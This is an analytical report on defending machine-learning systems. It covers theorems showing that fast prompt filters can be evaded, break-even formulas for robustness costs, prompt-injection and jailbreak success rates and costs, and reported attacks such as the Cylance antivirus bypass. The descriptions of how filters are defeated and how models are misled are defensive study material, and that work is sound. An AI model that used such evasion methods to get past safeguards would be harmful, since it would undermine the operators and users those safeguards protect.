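In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a tiny part of the space of possible inputs. They call such data "concentrated". In the earlier theorems, the same word means instead that every large set is close to nearly all inputs.

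The proof relies on the fact that, in high dimensions, nearly all of a region's volume lies close to its surface. Removing an outer layer 0.01 thick from a ball of radius 1 leaves 97% of its volume in three dimensions, but only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of it in 3,072 dimensions. A model can be robust only on inputs that lie deeper than ε inside the region it labels correctly. For most of a class's inputs to lie that deep, they must be packed into a very small space.

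Small volume is not sufficient for a robust classifier to exist, because two classes might occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues proved that one does exist if each class occupies a region that overlaps little with the others, even after those expand by 2ε. The classifier can then assign everything within ε of a region to that region's class. They also constructed an example in which one class gathers tightly around a single point on a sphere, the other spreads over the rest, and a flat boundary separates them robustly. This is consistent with an earlier impossibility theorem, whose bound gets weaker as the data become more tightly packed and allows any level of robustness for this example.

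Photographs plausibly satisfy the volume condition, since an image made of random pixel values almost never looks like a photograph. Pal and colleagues also cite human vision, which resists small changes well, as a sign that robust classifiers for natural images exist. This adds a different kind of support for the measurements of Prescott and colleagues. But the proof gives no general way to train such a classifier, so it is compatible with theorems showing that finding one can require impractical amounts of data or computing.

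### Filters that are faster than the model

Companies often put a small, fast filter in front of a large language model to reject harmful prompts, which is a form of admission control. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that for some models no such filter works. An attacker can produce prompts that make the model give harmful answers but that the filter cannot distinguish from innocent ones. Producing them takes about as much computing time as producing innocent prompts.

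The theorem has several premises:

- The filter runs much faster than the model.
- The filter's designer can send queries to the model, but the filter cannot look inside it while in use.
- The filter must let innocent prompts through, and there are many different innocent prompts.
- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are a cryptographic method for locking a message quickly in such a way that opening it takes a set amount of computing, even for someone with many computers working in parallel.

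A model with more computing time than a filter can extract a meaning from a prompt that the filter has no time to find. Since 1996, cryptographers have proposed several time-lock puzzles based on problems with no known shortcut, but the security of each rests on an unproven assumption. If every such puzzle turned out to have a shortcut, this proof would fail, although filters might still be unreliable for other reasons.

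The theorem covers specially constructed models, so an ordinary chatbot may have no comparable weakness. Ball and colleagues accept that these models may behave in contrived ways, but argue that weaknesses that looked artificial have become real before, citing a flaw in Ethereum contracts that attackers used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a particular model has hidden prompts of this kind.

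A defender could also use a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues answer that the defender might then use the filter in place of the model, and would have to make sure the filter itself was safe. Their concern about trust is fair, but it may still be reasonable to use both models if the second has a narrower job and the attacker has to fool both. The theorem also doesn't rule out monitors that read the model's internal signals, and Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires this kind of access.

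A defense can check the model's answers as well as its prompts. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that an output filter is easy to build when harm is easy to recognize in an answer. They proved a separate theorem for harm that is hard to recognize, such as a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. For any model, there is another model and a definition of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful answers from the first model's safe ones. This holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model, but it assumes that neither can consult the definition of harm while in use. The theorem therefore does not apply to filters for harm that is easy to recognize.

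Other versions of the theorem assume that the model helps the attacker, for example by sharing a secret key. In that case, even filters with far more computing time fail, and the proofs need weaker cryptographic assumptions. Another version covers filters that rewrite prompts instead of rejecting them. Tramèr's theorem about detectors ignores computing time and converts a robust detector into a classifier that may be impossibly slow. Neither theorem rules out a useful filter for a particular model, but together they give a designer two reasons to distrust a fast filter that supposedly stops everything.

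### Defending against one stated threat

The proofs show that bad cases exist: a task on which two attacks conflict, data on which every imperfect classifier is fragile and, given the cryptographic assumption, a model that fast filters cannot protect. They do not show that a particular photo classifier or chatbot falls under one of them. The measurements of concentration suggest that at least one of them does not apply to photo classifiers.

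The poor results on broad sets of attacks come from the methods people have tried so far. They are a good guide to what a designer can achieve today, but better methods could change them, as the rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 46% to 75% shows. On the artificial task, however, no amount of training could get past the 50% limit, because it applies to every possible classifier.

The assumptions behind all these arguments may not hold for a defense against one stated threat. If the attacker can make only ℓ∞ changes, it doesn't matter that resisting them conflicts with resisting ℓ1 changes. The digit network that failed against the other two norms still had 91.1% accuracy against the attack it was trained on. A certificate can guarantee a minimum accuracy for a stated budget. The main filter theorem doesn't apply to a filter with as much computing time as the model.

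The stated threat has to match what attackers can do. Dohmatob suggests that researchers might avoid his pessimistic results by limiting the attacker more tightly, including in the number of queries. A limit helps a deployed system only if something enforces it. A service can restrict queries per account, and someone who disguises malware has to keep the program working, but nothing forces a person uploading an altered photo to keep the changes within 8 brightness levels.

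Attackers can also respond to a good defense by switching to a kind of change it does not cover. Dai and colleagues therefore propose that designers plan for updates as well as robustness. Their standard, adversarial resilience, requires a model to keep resisting known attacks, offer some resistance to new ones and remain accurate on unaltered inputs. After a new attack appears, the defender must also restore robustness within a set time, using the altered inputs the system has received. The standard allows a new attack to succeed more often until the update is ready, and it works only if the defender notices the attack.

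## Calculating whether protection is worth its cost

A defense that stops only some attacks is worth having if it prevents more harm than it causes. In 2023, Raff and colleagues proposed a simple way to compare the two, and a later version appeared in the proceedings of a 2025 conference on AI and ethics. They define risk exposure as the probability of an attack multiplied by the cost of a successful one. They then look for the point where an ordinary model and a robust one have the same expected cost per prediction.

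### The break-even formula

The calculation uses these quantities:

- p is the share of all predictions that are attacks.
- c_a is the cost of an error that an attacker causes.
- s_n and s_r are the shares of attacks that succeed against the normal and the robust model.
- c_n is the cost of an ordinary error.
- A is the normal model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, and z is the accuracy lost by making it robust.
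- D is the extra cost of the robust model per prediction, including training.

The expected cost of one prediction is then

normal model: (1 − p)·c_n·(1 − A) + p·c_a·s_n

robust model: (1 − p)·c_n·(1 − A + z) + p·c_a·s_r + D

In each line, the first term is the cost of ordinary errors and the second is the cost of attacks. Subtracting one line from the other removes A, and protection pays when

p·c_a·(s_n − s_r) > (1 − p)·c_n·z + D

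The left side is the harm that protection prevents, and the right side is what it costs. D depends on how much the model is used. An extra $500,000 of training adds half a cent per prediction if the model makes 100 million predictions, but 50 cents if it makes 1 million.

Raff and colleagues' printed formulas contain errors, so it is safer to start from the expected costs. They write that the robust model stops every attack, but in their first equation it fails as often under attack as on ordinary inputs. Their second equation omits a z. When costs are equal, the printed version holds only if every prediction is an attack and the normal model never makes a mistake. The third equation subtracts the cost of attacks on the robust model instead of adding it. Their final results for equal costs are still correct for the first equation.

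### Three worked cases

Suppose first that both kinds of error cost the same, D is zero, the normal model is 95% accurate and 1% of predictions are attacks. Suppose also that every attack on the normal model succeeds, while the robust model is equally accurate with and without attacks. The condition then reduces to z < p·A, so the robust model must give up less than 0.95 percentage points of accuracy to be worth using. In 10,000 predictions, the normal model gets all 100 attacks wrong and 495 of the other 9,900 inputs, for a total of 595 errors. A robust model with 94.05% accuracy makes the same number.

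If the robust model stopped every attack, it could lose slightly more, 1.01 points. Both limits are well below what robust models lose in practice. The smallest average loss in *VanillaBench*, measured against matching designs, is 3.50 points.

Training costs narrow the margin further. If the robust model loses 0.5 points, protection pays only if an error costs more than $1.11 when D is half a cent, or more than $111 when D is 50 cents. Raff and colleagues' condition implies that a robust model brings the greatest benefit when the normal model is most accurate, although they write the opposite. If the normal model is 60% accurate, the robust model can lose only 0.6 points before protection stops paying.

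The second case uses measured figures from *VanillaBench*, where the average CIFAR-10 model loses 7.59 points of accuracy and has a robust accuracy of 53.44% at 8/255. If, as before, 1% of predictions are attacks, all of them fool the normal model and D is zero, then in 10,000 predictions the robust model prevents about 53 of the 100 adversarial errors but makes about 751 more ordinary ones. Protection is therefore worthwhile only if an adversarial error is more than about 14 times as harmful as an ordinary one.

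In the third case, attacks are 100 times rarer, at 1 in 10,000 predictions. The robust model still prevents 53 errors per 100 attacks, but 100 attacks now occur over a million predictions, and the model makes almost 76,000 more ordinary errors on those. An adversarial error must do about 1,420 times as much harm as an ordinary one for the robust model to be worth using. The table repeats the calculation for other models.

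| Robust model | Accuracy lost | Robust accuracy | Break-even cost ratio, 1% attacks | Break-even cost ratio, 0.01% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, average | 7.59 points | 53.44% | 14 | 1,420 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, average | 3.50 points | 76.36% | 4.5 | 458 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, average | 8.52 points | 46.69% | 18 | 1,825 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, MeanSparse | 5.90 points | 75.28% | 7.8 | 784 |

The accuracy loss for MeanSparse is measured against the best ordinary model of any design, so it probably overstates the loss from robustness alone. Even so, the most robust model on the leaderboard requires a cost ratio only about half the average. *VanillaBench* compares lost accuracy to an insurance premium and suggests that a loss of 2 points may be acceptable, while 10 may make a model unusable. Whether a loss is acceptable depends on how common attacks are. With a robust accuracy of 53.44%,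 a 2-point loss requires a cost ratio of 3.7 if attacks account for 1% of predictions, and 374 if they account for 0.01%.

The ratio can be high, as in Raff and colleagues' example of a model that approves loans. A lender can often recover money from an ordinary borrower who should have been refused, but an attacker may have moved the money to a country that will not cooperate. If the lender loses $500 on a loan to the ordinary borrower and $10,000 on a loan to the attacker, the ratio is 20. At the average CIFAR-10 figures, that ratio would justify protection if 1% of applications were attacks, but not if 0.01% were.

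### Estimating the share of attacks

Most operators do not know p. Raff and colleagues recommend auditing a random sample of predictions by having people carefully label the inputs. Even an audit that finds no attacks puts an upper limit on p. If p were 0.1%, the probability of drawing 3,000 predictions without an attack would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. An operator who finds none can therefore be 95% confident that p is below about 0.1%.

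For n checked predictions, the limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

The formula shows how large an audit needs to be. If an adversarial error costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, the average robust CIFAR-10 model is worth its cost once p exceeds about 1 in 7,000. To show that p is lower than this, an auditor must check about 21,000 predictions and find no attacks. At 30 seconds each, that takes about 176 hours, compared with 25 hours for 3,000 predictions.

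The limit is a poor choice for p in the formula because it is the highest plausible value and so favors protection. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) illustrates the problem with a medical case. Smith's newborn daughter tested positive for a disorder that affects about 1 baby in 250,000, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. With the rule of three's supposedly cautious upper limit for the false-positive rate, the chance that she had the disorder was 1.8%, about a third of the 5.3% obtained with the paper's best estimate of the rate, 1 in 14,000.

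Winkler and colleagues recommend averaging all plausible values of p, weighted by their probability. This requires an assumption about how likely each value was before the audit. If every value from 0 to 100% was equally likely, the average after 3,000 predictions without an attack is 0.033%. Another standard assumption gives 0.017%. Both assumptions imply a 50% chance, before the audit, that most predictions are attacks. That is far too high for nearly any system, so experience with similar systems is a better starting point.

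An audit also works only if the auditors can recognize attacks. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thorough the search was before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If auditors recognize only half of attacks, the limit from 3,000 predictions doubles to 0.2%. Small perturbations are especially hard to recognize because the auditor sees only a normal picture with the wrong label. A model with 95% accuracy makes about 150 such errors in 3,000 predictions without any attacker.

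Auditors may also suspect attacks where there are none. *Substantiating freedom from parasitic infection by combining transmission model predictions* gives a formula for surveys with imperfect tests, which applies equally well here:

share of predictions flagged = p·(share of attacks recognized) + (1 − p)·(share of ordinary inputs wrongly suspected)

Suppose auditors recognize 80% of attacks and wrongly suspect 1 ordinary input in 1,000. If p, the share of inputs that are attacks, is 0.1%, they will flag an average of about 5.4 of 3,000 predictions, compared with 3 if there are no attacks. Auditors cannot reliably tell these cases apart from a single audit. Information about users can help. Raff and colleagues describe a customer of a translation service who appears to live in France but requests translations between many pairs of languages, none of which include French. This is a reason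 to check for an attack, though not proof of one.

### Repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again. The best recent figures on this come from tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or file that an AI agent reads while working for someone else. Anthropic published them in July 2026 in the system card for Claude Opus 5, its report on the model's testing. The tests used a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan had built with government institutes and AI developers from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks that had worked on several models.

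A single attempt against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the 15-attempt rate would have been 1 − 0.969¹⁵, or 38%. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for 15, compared with about 3% for 15 independent attempts.

Attempts are not independent because some targets are much easier than others. Suppose attacks work 14% of the time in 22% of situations and never in the rest. The average success rate is 3.1%, but the chance of succeeding within 15 attempts is only about 20%, because repeated attempts don't help in the other situations. Other tests in the same system card show this clustering. When Claude Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen, about 15 of 2,800 attacks succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. If every attempt had been equally likely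 to work, successes would have appeared in about nine scenarios.

Many attackers need to succeed only once. The left side of the break-even formula should then count campaigns instead of predictions:

a·c_a·(S_n − S_r)

Here a is the number of campaigns per prediction, and S_n and S_r are the chances that a campaign succeeds at least once against the normal and the protected system. Repeated attempts can greatly reduce the value of a defense. In Anthropic's coding tests, a screening tool that looks for hidden instructions cut the success rate of individual attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%, a reduction of 70%. But with 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker succeeded in 15 of 40 scenarios with the tool and 23 without it, a reduction of 35%.

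How many attempts an attacker gets depends on the system. Anthropic points out that repeated attempts make detection more likely. But a single hidden instruction on a public web page can reach every agent that reads the page, so an attacker may get thousands of attempts without repeating anything.

All these rates are values of s and must be multiplied by the frequency of attacks. In OpenAI's own tests, 3.77% of indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* notes that this is not the probability of a breach in real use. Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, but that developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. For the cost calculation, blocking specific cases is enough if those are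 the cases attackers use.

### The cost of a detector's false alarms

A detector leaves the model's accuracy unchanged but rejects some legitimate inputs. Let d be the share of attacks it catches, f its false-alarm rate and c_f the cost of handling a rejected input. If every attack would succeed without the detector, it pays when

p·d·c_a > (1 − p)·f·c_f + p·d·c_f + D

This is the earlier formula with d in place of s_n − s_r, f in place of z and c_f in place of c_n. The only new term, p·d·c_f, is the cost of handling the attacks the detector catches. If D is zero, the break-even ratio of c_a to c_f is the number of rejected inputs divided by the number of attacks among them.

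The detector in the earlier example, which catches 90% of attacks with 1% false alarms, rejected 1,089 inputs, of which 90 were attacks. It is therefore worth using only if a successful attack costs the defender more than about 12 times as much as a rejection. If a reviewer paid $20 an hour spends 30 seconds on each rejected image, a rejection costs about 17 cents, so a successful attack must cost more than about $2. If each rejection makes a self-driving car stop in traffic, a successful attack must cost far more to justify the detector.

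At the same rate of 1 attack in 1,000, feature squeezing on CIFAR-10 has a break-even ratio of about 59. Its stricter limit on false alarms lowers the ratio to about 22, although the detector then catches fewer attacks. A lower break-even ratio doesn't always mean a better detector. If an attack does more than about 162 times as much harm as a rejection, the additional attacks caught by the original setting outweigh its additional false alarms. Against attackers who know how to evade the detector, d may be close to zero, and the detector is then never worth using.

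False-alarm rates need to be estimated as carefully as attack rates. *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) recalculated the case of the newborn with a false-positive rate of 1 in 13,000 instead of zero, and the share of positive results that were correct fell from 100% to 4.9%. The same drop in a detector's share of correct alarms would raise the break-even ratio from 1 to about 20.

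Sending rejected inputs elsewhere can also create new risks. Anthropic's later system card, for Claude Fable 5.1, describes classifiers that look for requests related to cyberattacks or dangerous biology and pass them to an older model. In one coding test of prompt injection, 95% of requests went to the older model, and 9.77% of the attacks on it succeeded. None succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. By the rule of three, the attack success rate against Fable 5.1 would be below about 0.8%, if those requests were comparable to the ones passed to the older model. Screening for cyberattacks and dangerous biology had made the system more vulnerable to prompt injection, so s_r was higher than s_n for that threat.

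### Limits of the calculation

The formula treats p as fixed, but attackers respond to defenses. Suppose each attempt costs an attacker $2 and a success brings in $100. With a success rate of 3.1%, an attempt earns $3.10 on average and is worth making. With a rate of 0.2%, it earns 20 cents on average, and a rational attacker stops. The defense then saves the whole cost of the attacks, p·c_a·s_n, including the cost of attacks it would have failed to stop. An auditor would find almost no attacks and might wrongly conclude that the defense was unnecessary.

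Attackers can also improve. For Claude Opus 5, the chance of a successful prompt injection within 15 attempts was 2.0% in July 2026 and 4.8% on a later, larger version of the benchmark. Gray Swan also trained a stronger version of its automated attacker for coding tasks, and the table shows how the screening tool performed against it.

| Attacker | Successful attempts, no screening | Successful attempts, screening | Scenarios broken, no screening | Scenarios broken, screening |
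|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Stronger version | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

Per attempt, the tool prevented about 32 times as many successes against the stronger attacker as against the earlier one. But when an attacker has 200 attempts and needs only one success, the tool was useful against the earlier attacker but worthless against the stronger one. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker more capable than a realistic one, because it was trained on the same 40 scenarios used in the test. Even so, the comparison shows that a value of s measured with earlier attacks may not hold for later ones.

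Raff and colleagues expect p to rise over time for companies that improve only their ordinary security, because fooling the model eventually becomes the easiest way in. They therefore advise including robustness in long-term plans, even though they recommend against robust models for most companies today.

Average costs can also mislead when a single loss could be ruinous. Suppose a company with $5 million in reserves faces a 1% chance each year of an attack that would cost it $20 million. The expected loss is $200,000 a year, so by the formula, protection that costs $300,000 a year isn't worth buying. But without it, the company has nearly a 10% chance of bankruptcy within ten years, and its owners might reasonably pay to reduce that. Protection also differs from insurance here, because an insurer pays after a loss, while a robust model only makes the loss less likely. If the model stopped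 53.44% of attacks, the chance of bankruptcy within ten years would still be about 4.6%. An operator may also leave out losses that fall on other people, such as a pedestrian whom a car fails to recognize, and the calculation will then understate what protection is worth to society.

Most of the inputs to this calculation are guesses. Raff and colleagues rate p as low for black-box evasion, medium for gray-box evasion and close to zero for white-box evasion, and say these ratings rest partly on their own judgment. The worked cases also assume that every attack fools the normal model, but Raff and colleagues report that attacks with imperfect knowledge of the target succeeded at most 33% of the time in realistic tests. At that rate, the average robust CIFAR-10 model, which gets 12.5% of images wrong even without an attack, could prevent at most about 20 adversarial errors per 100 attacks.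 If 1% of inputs were attacks, the break-even ratio would rise from 14 to at least 37. If attackers use stickers or rotations instead of changes within 8/255, s_n − s_r may be close to zero.

Uncertainties in the inputs multiply. If p could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, and an adversarial error could do 10 to 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the estimated benefit varies by a factor of 10,000, so a single estimate means little. It is more useful to calculate the break-even point and judge whether the true figure could plausibly lie beyond it. For protection to break even at a photo-sorting service with 1 attack in 10,000 predictions, an adversarial error would have to do 1,420 times as much harm as an ordinary one, which is hard to imagine if the worst result is a misfiled picture. At a bank, a fraudulent transfer could easily do that much more harm than an ordinary error that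 wastes a minute of a customer's time.

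## Which attacks happen, and cheaper ways to reduce the risk

An operator can start estimating how often attacks happen by looking at reported attacks. Raff and colleagues sort attacks on machine learning into three types. Poisoning changes the training data. Inversion and model stealing use a model's answers to recover its training data or to copy the model. Evasion fools a finished model with adversarial examples. The table shows how they rate each type for an average company, depending on what the attacker knows.

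| Attack | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Inversion and model stealing | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

"Solvable" means there is a good remedy that doesn't require a robust model. For example, a company can defend against inversion with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the model's answers reveal little about any one person in the training data. "Impractical" means the attacker would need so much access that they could carry out easier attacks instead. Someone who can secretly alter a hospital's scans to change a diagnosis could more easily alter the patient's record.

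### Eight reported cases

Raff and colleagues then reviewed eight attacks that others had described as real or practical. Most came from ATLAS, the US nonprofit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

| Case | Who was responsible | Remedy, according to Raff and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious files that the Cylance antivirus program accepted | Security researchers | A robust model |
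| Face-recognition code and training data exposed online | The company, by mistake | Offline storage of the original data, then a robust model |
| Emails that got past a Proofpoint spam filter | Security researchers | None needed, since other parts of the filter still worked |
| False invoices approved by face recognition at a Chinese tax office | Criminals, who took $77 million | Fingerprints, or registration in person |
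| A printed patch on a hat that defeats face recognition | Academics | Cropping the image, or a person who notices the patch |
| A sound that fools speaker verification | Academics | Accepting only registered devices |
| A copied translation model | Academics | None needed, since copying every language pair would take over 5,000 attacks |
| Google search results that turned up in Bing | Microsoft, according to Google | None needed |

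Only the tax fraud clearly involved criminals who fooled a model. They used stolen photos and deepfakes that imitated a live person, so adversarial training against small perturbations would probably not have stopped them. The review is weak evidence of how common attacks are overall, because Raff and colleagues left out poorly documented cases and manual attacks.

They concluded that a robust model is most useful after a theft of data or code, which can turn outsiders into white-box attackers, or when a company has to install its model on customers' devices, where a determined attacker can take it apart. Cylance was in the second situation.

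### The Cylance bypass

Cylance's antivirus program used a neural network to score files from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless). On July 18, 2019, the Australian security company Skylight Cyber published *Cylance, I Kill You!*, which showed that adding certain harmless text to a malicious file could make the program accept it. The score of one well-known hacking tool rose from −852 to +999. The method worked on all ten of the top malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

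On August 1, the CERT Coordination Center issued a public warning, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The center put the success rate at about 85%, while Cylance found 50% in its own tests. According to the warning, an unskilled attacker could use the method with little effort and without rewriting the malware.

Skylight's researchers said they were not AI experts, and they computed no gradients. They studied the copy of the model that came with the product and found that it relied heavily on text inside files. This was white-box evasion, which Raff and colleagues rate as impractical for an average company, but it was practical here because anyone could buy the home edition and examine it. Lowd and Meek had exploited the same kind of weakness more than a decade earlier, using well-chosen words to get past spam filters.

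Skylight had not told Cylance before publishing, as Loeb (2019) noted in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*. By July 21, Cylance had released a fix with three parts:

- The program checked files for signs of tampering before scoring them.
- The model detected when a few features had too much influence on the score.
- Cylance removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

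Cylance said it had fully fixed the problem, and SecurityWeek reported that the company had played down its impact. The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the text that Skylight had used, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. The center inferred this from attacks on image classifiers and knew of no public evidence on whether files were as easy to manipulate. On September 7, Skylight reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. It had no access to the business edition, so it could not check the fix there.

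Raff and colleagues regard robust machine learning as one of the few workable remedies in this case, but it doesn't have to involve adversarial training. They recommend defenses that use knowledge of the specific problem, which can be stronger and cheaper than general ones. For example, in a malware detector from 2019, adding content to a file can raise its malicious score but never lower it, so padding the file with harmless text cannot help the attacker.

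### What attackers do in practice

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers usually rely on simple tricks. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and harms, and found no incident that involved gradients or adversarial examples of the kind researchers study.

They also examined a security company's detector for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 pages, and human experts had to review them. Most were unlike anything in the training data. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) lists how often each trick appeared in 100 pages that the detector handled badly. The most common were an altered style for the company's name (25 pages), a blurry logo (23) and cropping (20). Sixteen pages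 left out the company's name.

This sample could easily have missed more sophisticated attacks, because it included only pages the detector was uncertain about. An adversarial example that made the detector confidently wrong would have been left out. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

More recent evidence also points to simple methods. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026) examined about 1,300 ready-made kits for building phishing sites and found most of them simple and predictable. *TraceScope* (2026) describes attackers who evade logo-based detectors by using pages without a logo. Existing detectors caught at most about 12% of these pages. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats a claim from an earlier paper by Apruzzese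 and others that there is no concrete evidence of attackers using gradients to evade network intrusion detectors, so it adds no independent evidence.

Simple attacks can still do a lot of damage. In the break-even calculation, attacks may therefore be common while those within a budget of 8/255 are rare. Training a model to resist small pixel changes gives it no particular protection against a page with no logo.

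### Current ATLAS cases

MITRE has labeled the techniques in ATLAS by strength of evidence since October 2025. According to its *Updates* (2025), a technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a test on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident.

Researchers or authorized test teams carried out the attacks in six of the ten cases numbered 8 to 17 in the July 2026 edition of MITRE's *ATLAS*. In one of the six, researchers trained a copy of Kaspersky's commercial malware detector, used the copy's gradients to alter malicious files, and got most of them past the real detector.

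In another of the ten cases, a fraudster applied for unemployment benefits in California under stolen identities. He obtained fake driver's licenses with photos of himself in wigs, then sent them with selfies to ID.me, a company that verifies identities. Its system matched the faces, and some of the claims went forward. Both the licenses and the selfies showed his face, so even a perfectly robust face matcher would have accepted them.

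Newer additions to ATLAS focus more on language models and AI agents. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report that one project helped add more than 20 cases and 45 techniques. In *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, Sundar (2026) describes an analysis of incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that can complete tasks without continuous human oversight.

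### Why past attacks may be a poor guide

Few attacks have been reported, but more may have happened. A successful adversarial example looks like an ordinary model error, so the victim may never suspect an attacker. Companies that do discover an attack have little reason to publicize it.

New uses of AI can also make old attacks more valuable. People now ask AI assistants to check whether a photograph is real or a product is safe, and an attacker can use an invisible change to mislead the assistant without the person noticing. Before people used AI this way, critics could reasonably say that attackers had no need for invisible changes, since nobody compares a phishing page with the original.

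In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues, who had fooled commercial models by using ordinary PGD on public ones, tested this with photographs of eight well-documented historical events. They altered each photo so that the public models would represent it similarly to the phrase "fake news", then asked six commercial models whether the event was real.

| Model | Answers calling the event fake |
|---|---|
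| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% |

In a second test, they altered photos of ten celebrities so that a model would mistake one for another. Four models failed to name the person in the photo 84% to 96% of the time, but named the person the attacker had chosen only 22% to 54% of the time. Images with prominent text were harder to disguise, because the models could read the text.

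These tests show what an attacker could do but don't measure how often attacks happen. The method is more than a decade old, needs no access to the target's weights, and is well suited to spreading false information, which plenty of people already want to do. An operator whose model gives the public advice about images should not assume that attacks will stay rare because they have been rare so far.

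### What an attack costs

Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, which leaves out the attacker's own time. Apruzzese and colleagues give the example of a 2021 competition to evade phishing detectors. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker in a hurry might have preferred the third-place team's method.

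AI agents could reduce the expertise and time that adversarial attacks require. They can already break some published defenses without human help, and criminals have begun to use AI in other kinds of attack. In October 2026, MITRE added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to ATT&CK, its catalogue of conventional cyberattacks (*Updates*, 2026). This weakens the argument that attackers lack the skill to use adversarial examples, though it isn't evidence that they use them.

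The best recent estimates of attackers' costs are for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model past its safeguards. The nonprofit FAR.AI tested four models in July 2026 and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). A jailbreak counts as universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cyberattacks.

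| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields tested, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; over $14,000 |

The figures are for an attacker who puts in little effort and already has FAR.AI's tools. An expert could do better, and for some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold. The $14,000 figure also covers only the kinds of attack that FAR.AI ran.

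Because a universal jailbreak is reusable, its cost per use can be very low. Spread over 1,000 uses, $58 comes to about 6 cents each and $14,000 to $14 each. The $14,000 price would deter someone who earns a dollar per use, but not someone who needs a single success and values it at a million dollars. An attacker can also switch to a weaker model that is capable enough for the task, so one company's safeguards may only move the harm elsewhere.

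### Measures outside the model

In the break-even calculation, the expected loss from attacks per prediction is p·c_a·s, where p is the frequency of attacks, c_a is the loss from a successful attack, and s is the attack success rate. A robust model mainly lowers s. Measures outside the model can lower any of the three, usually without making the model less accurate.

| Measure | Term it mainly lowers | Main weakness |
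|---|---|---|
| Require a verified account or payment card | p | Attackers can use stolen identities |
| Limit queries per user | s | Does not stop examples made on another model |
| Return less detailed answers | s | Some attacks need only the final label |
| Add a second, different check | s | Both checks may fail on the same input |
| Have people review costly decisions | s | Slow and expensive at scale |
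| Retrain the model often | s | Old examples may still work on the new model |
| Cap or delay payments | c_a | Inconveniences honest users |

Access limits work if getting past them is harder or riskier than fooling the model. Query limits mostly slow attackers down. If an attack needs 1,000 queries and the service allows each account 20 a day, the attack takes 50 days with one account but five with ten.

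Attackers learn less about a model when its outputs are less detailed. In the Proofpoint case, the filter left its scores in email headers. Researchers sent many messages, collected the scores and used them to train a copy of the model. Removing the scores would have made this much harder. Raff and colleagues suggest that a face-recognition service should likewise report only whether two faces match.

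A second check helps most if it relies on different evidence from the first. If two checks each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both, but if they miss the same attacks, 10% still get through. Letting an AI assistant search the web may be a weak second check on a photo, because an altered photo can mislead the search too. Zhang and colleagues found that an altered photo of Donald Trump made Google's reverse image search return results about Elon Musk. Checking the sender's device or payment history would not share this weakness.

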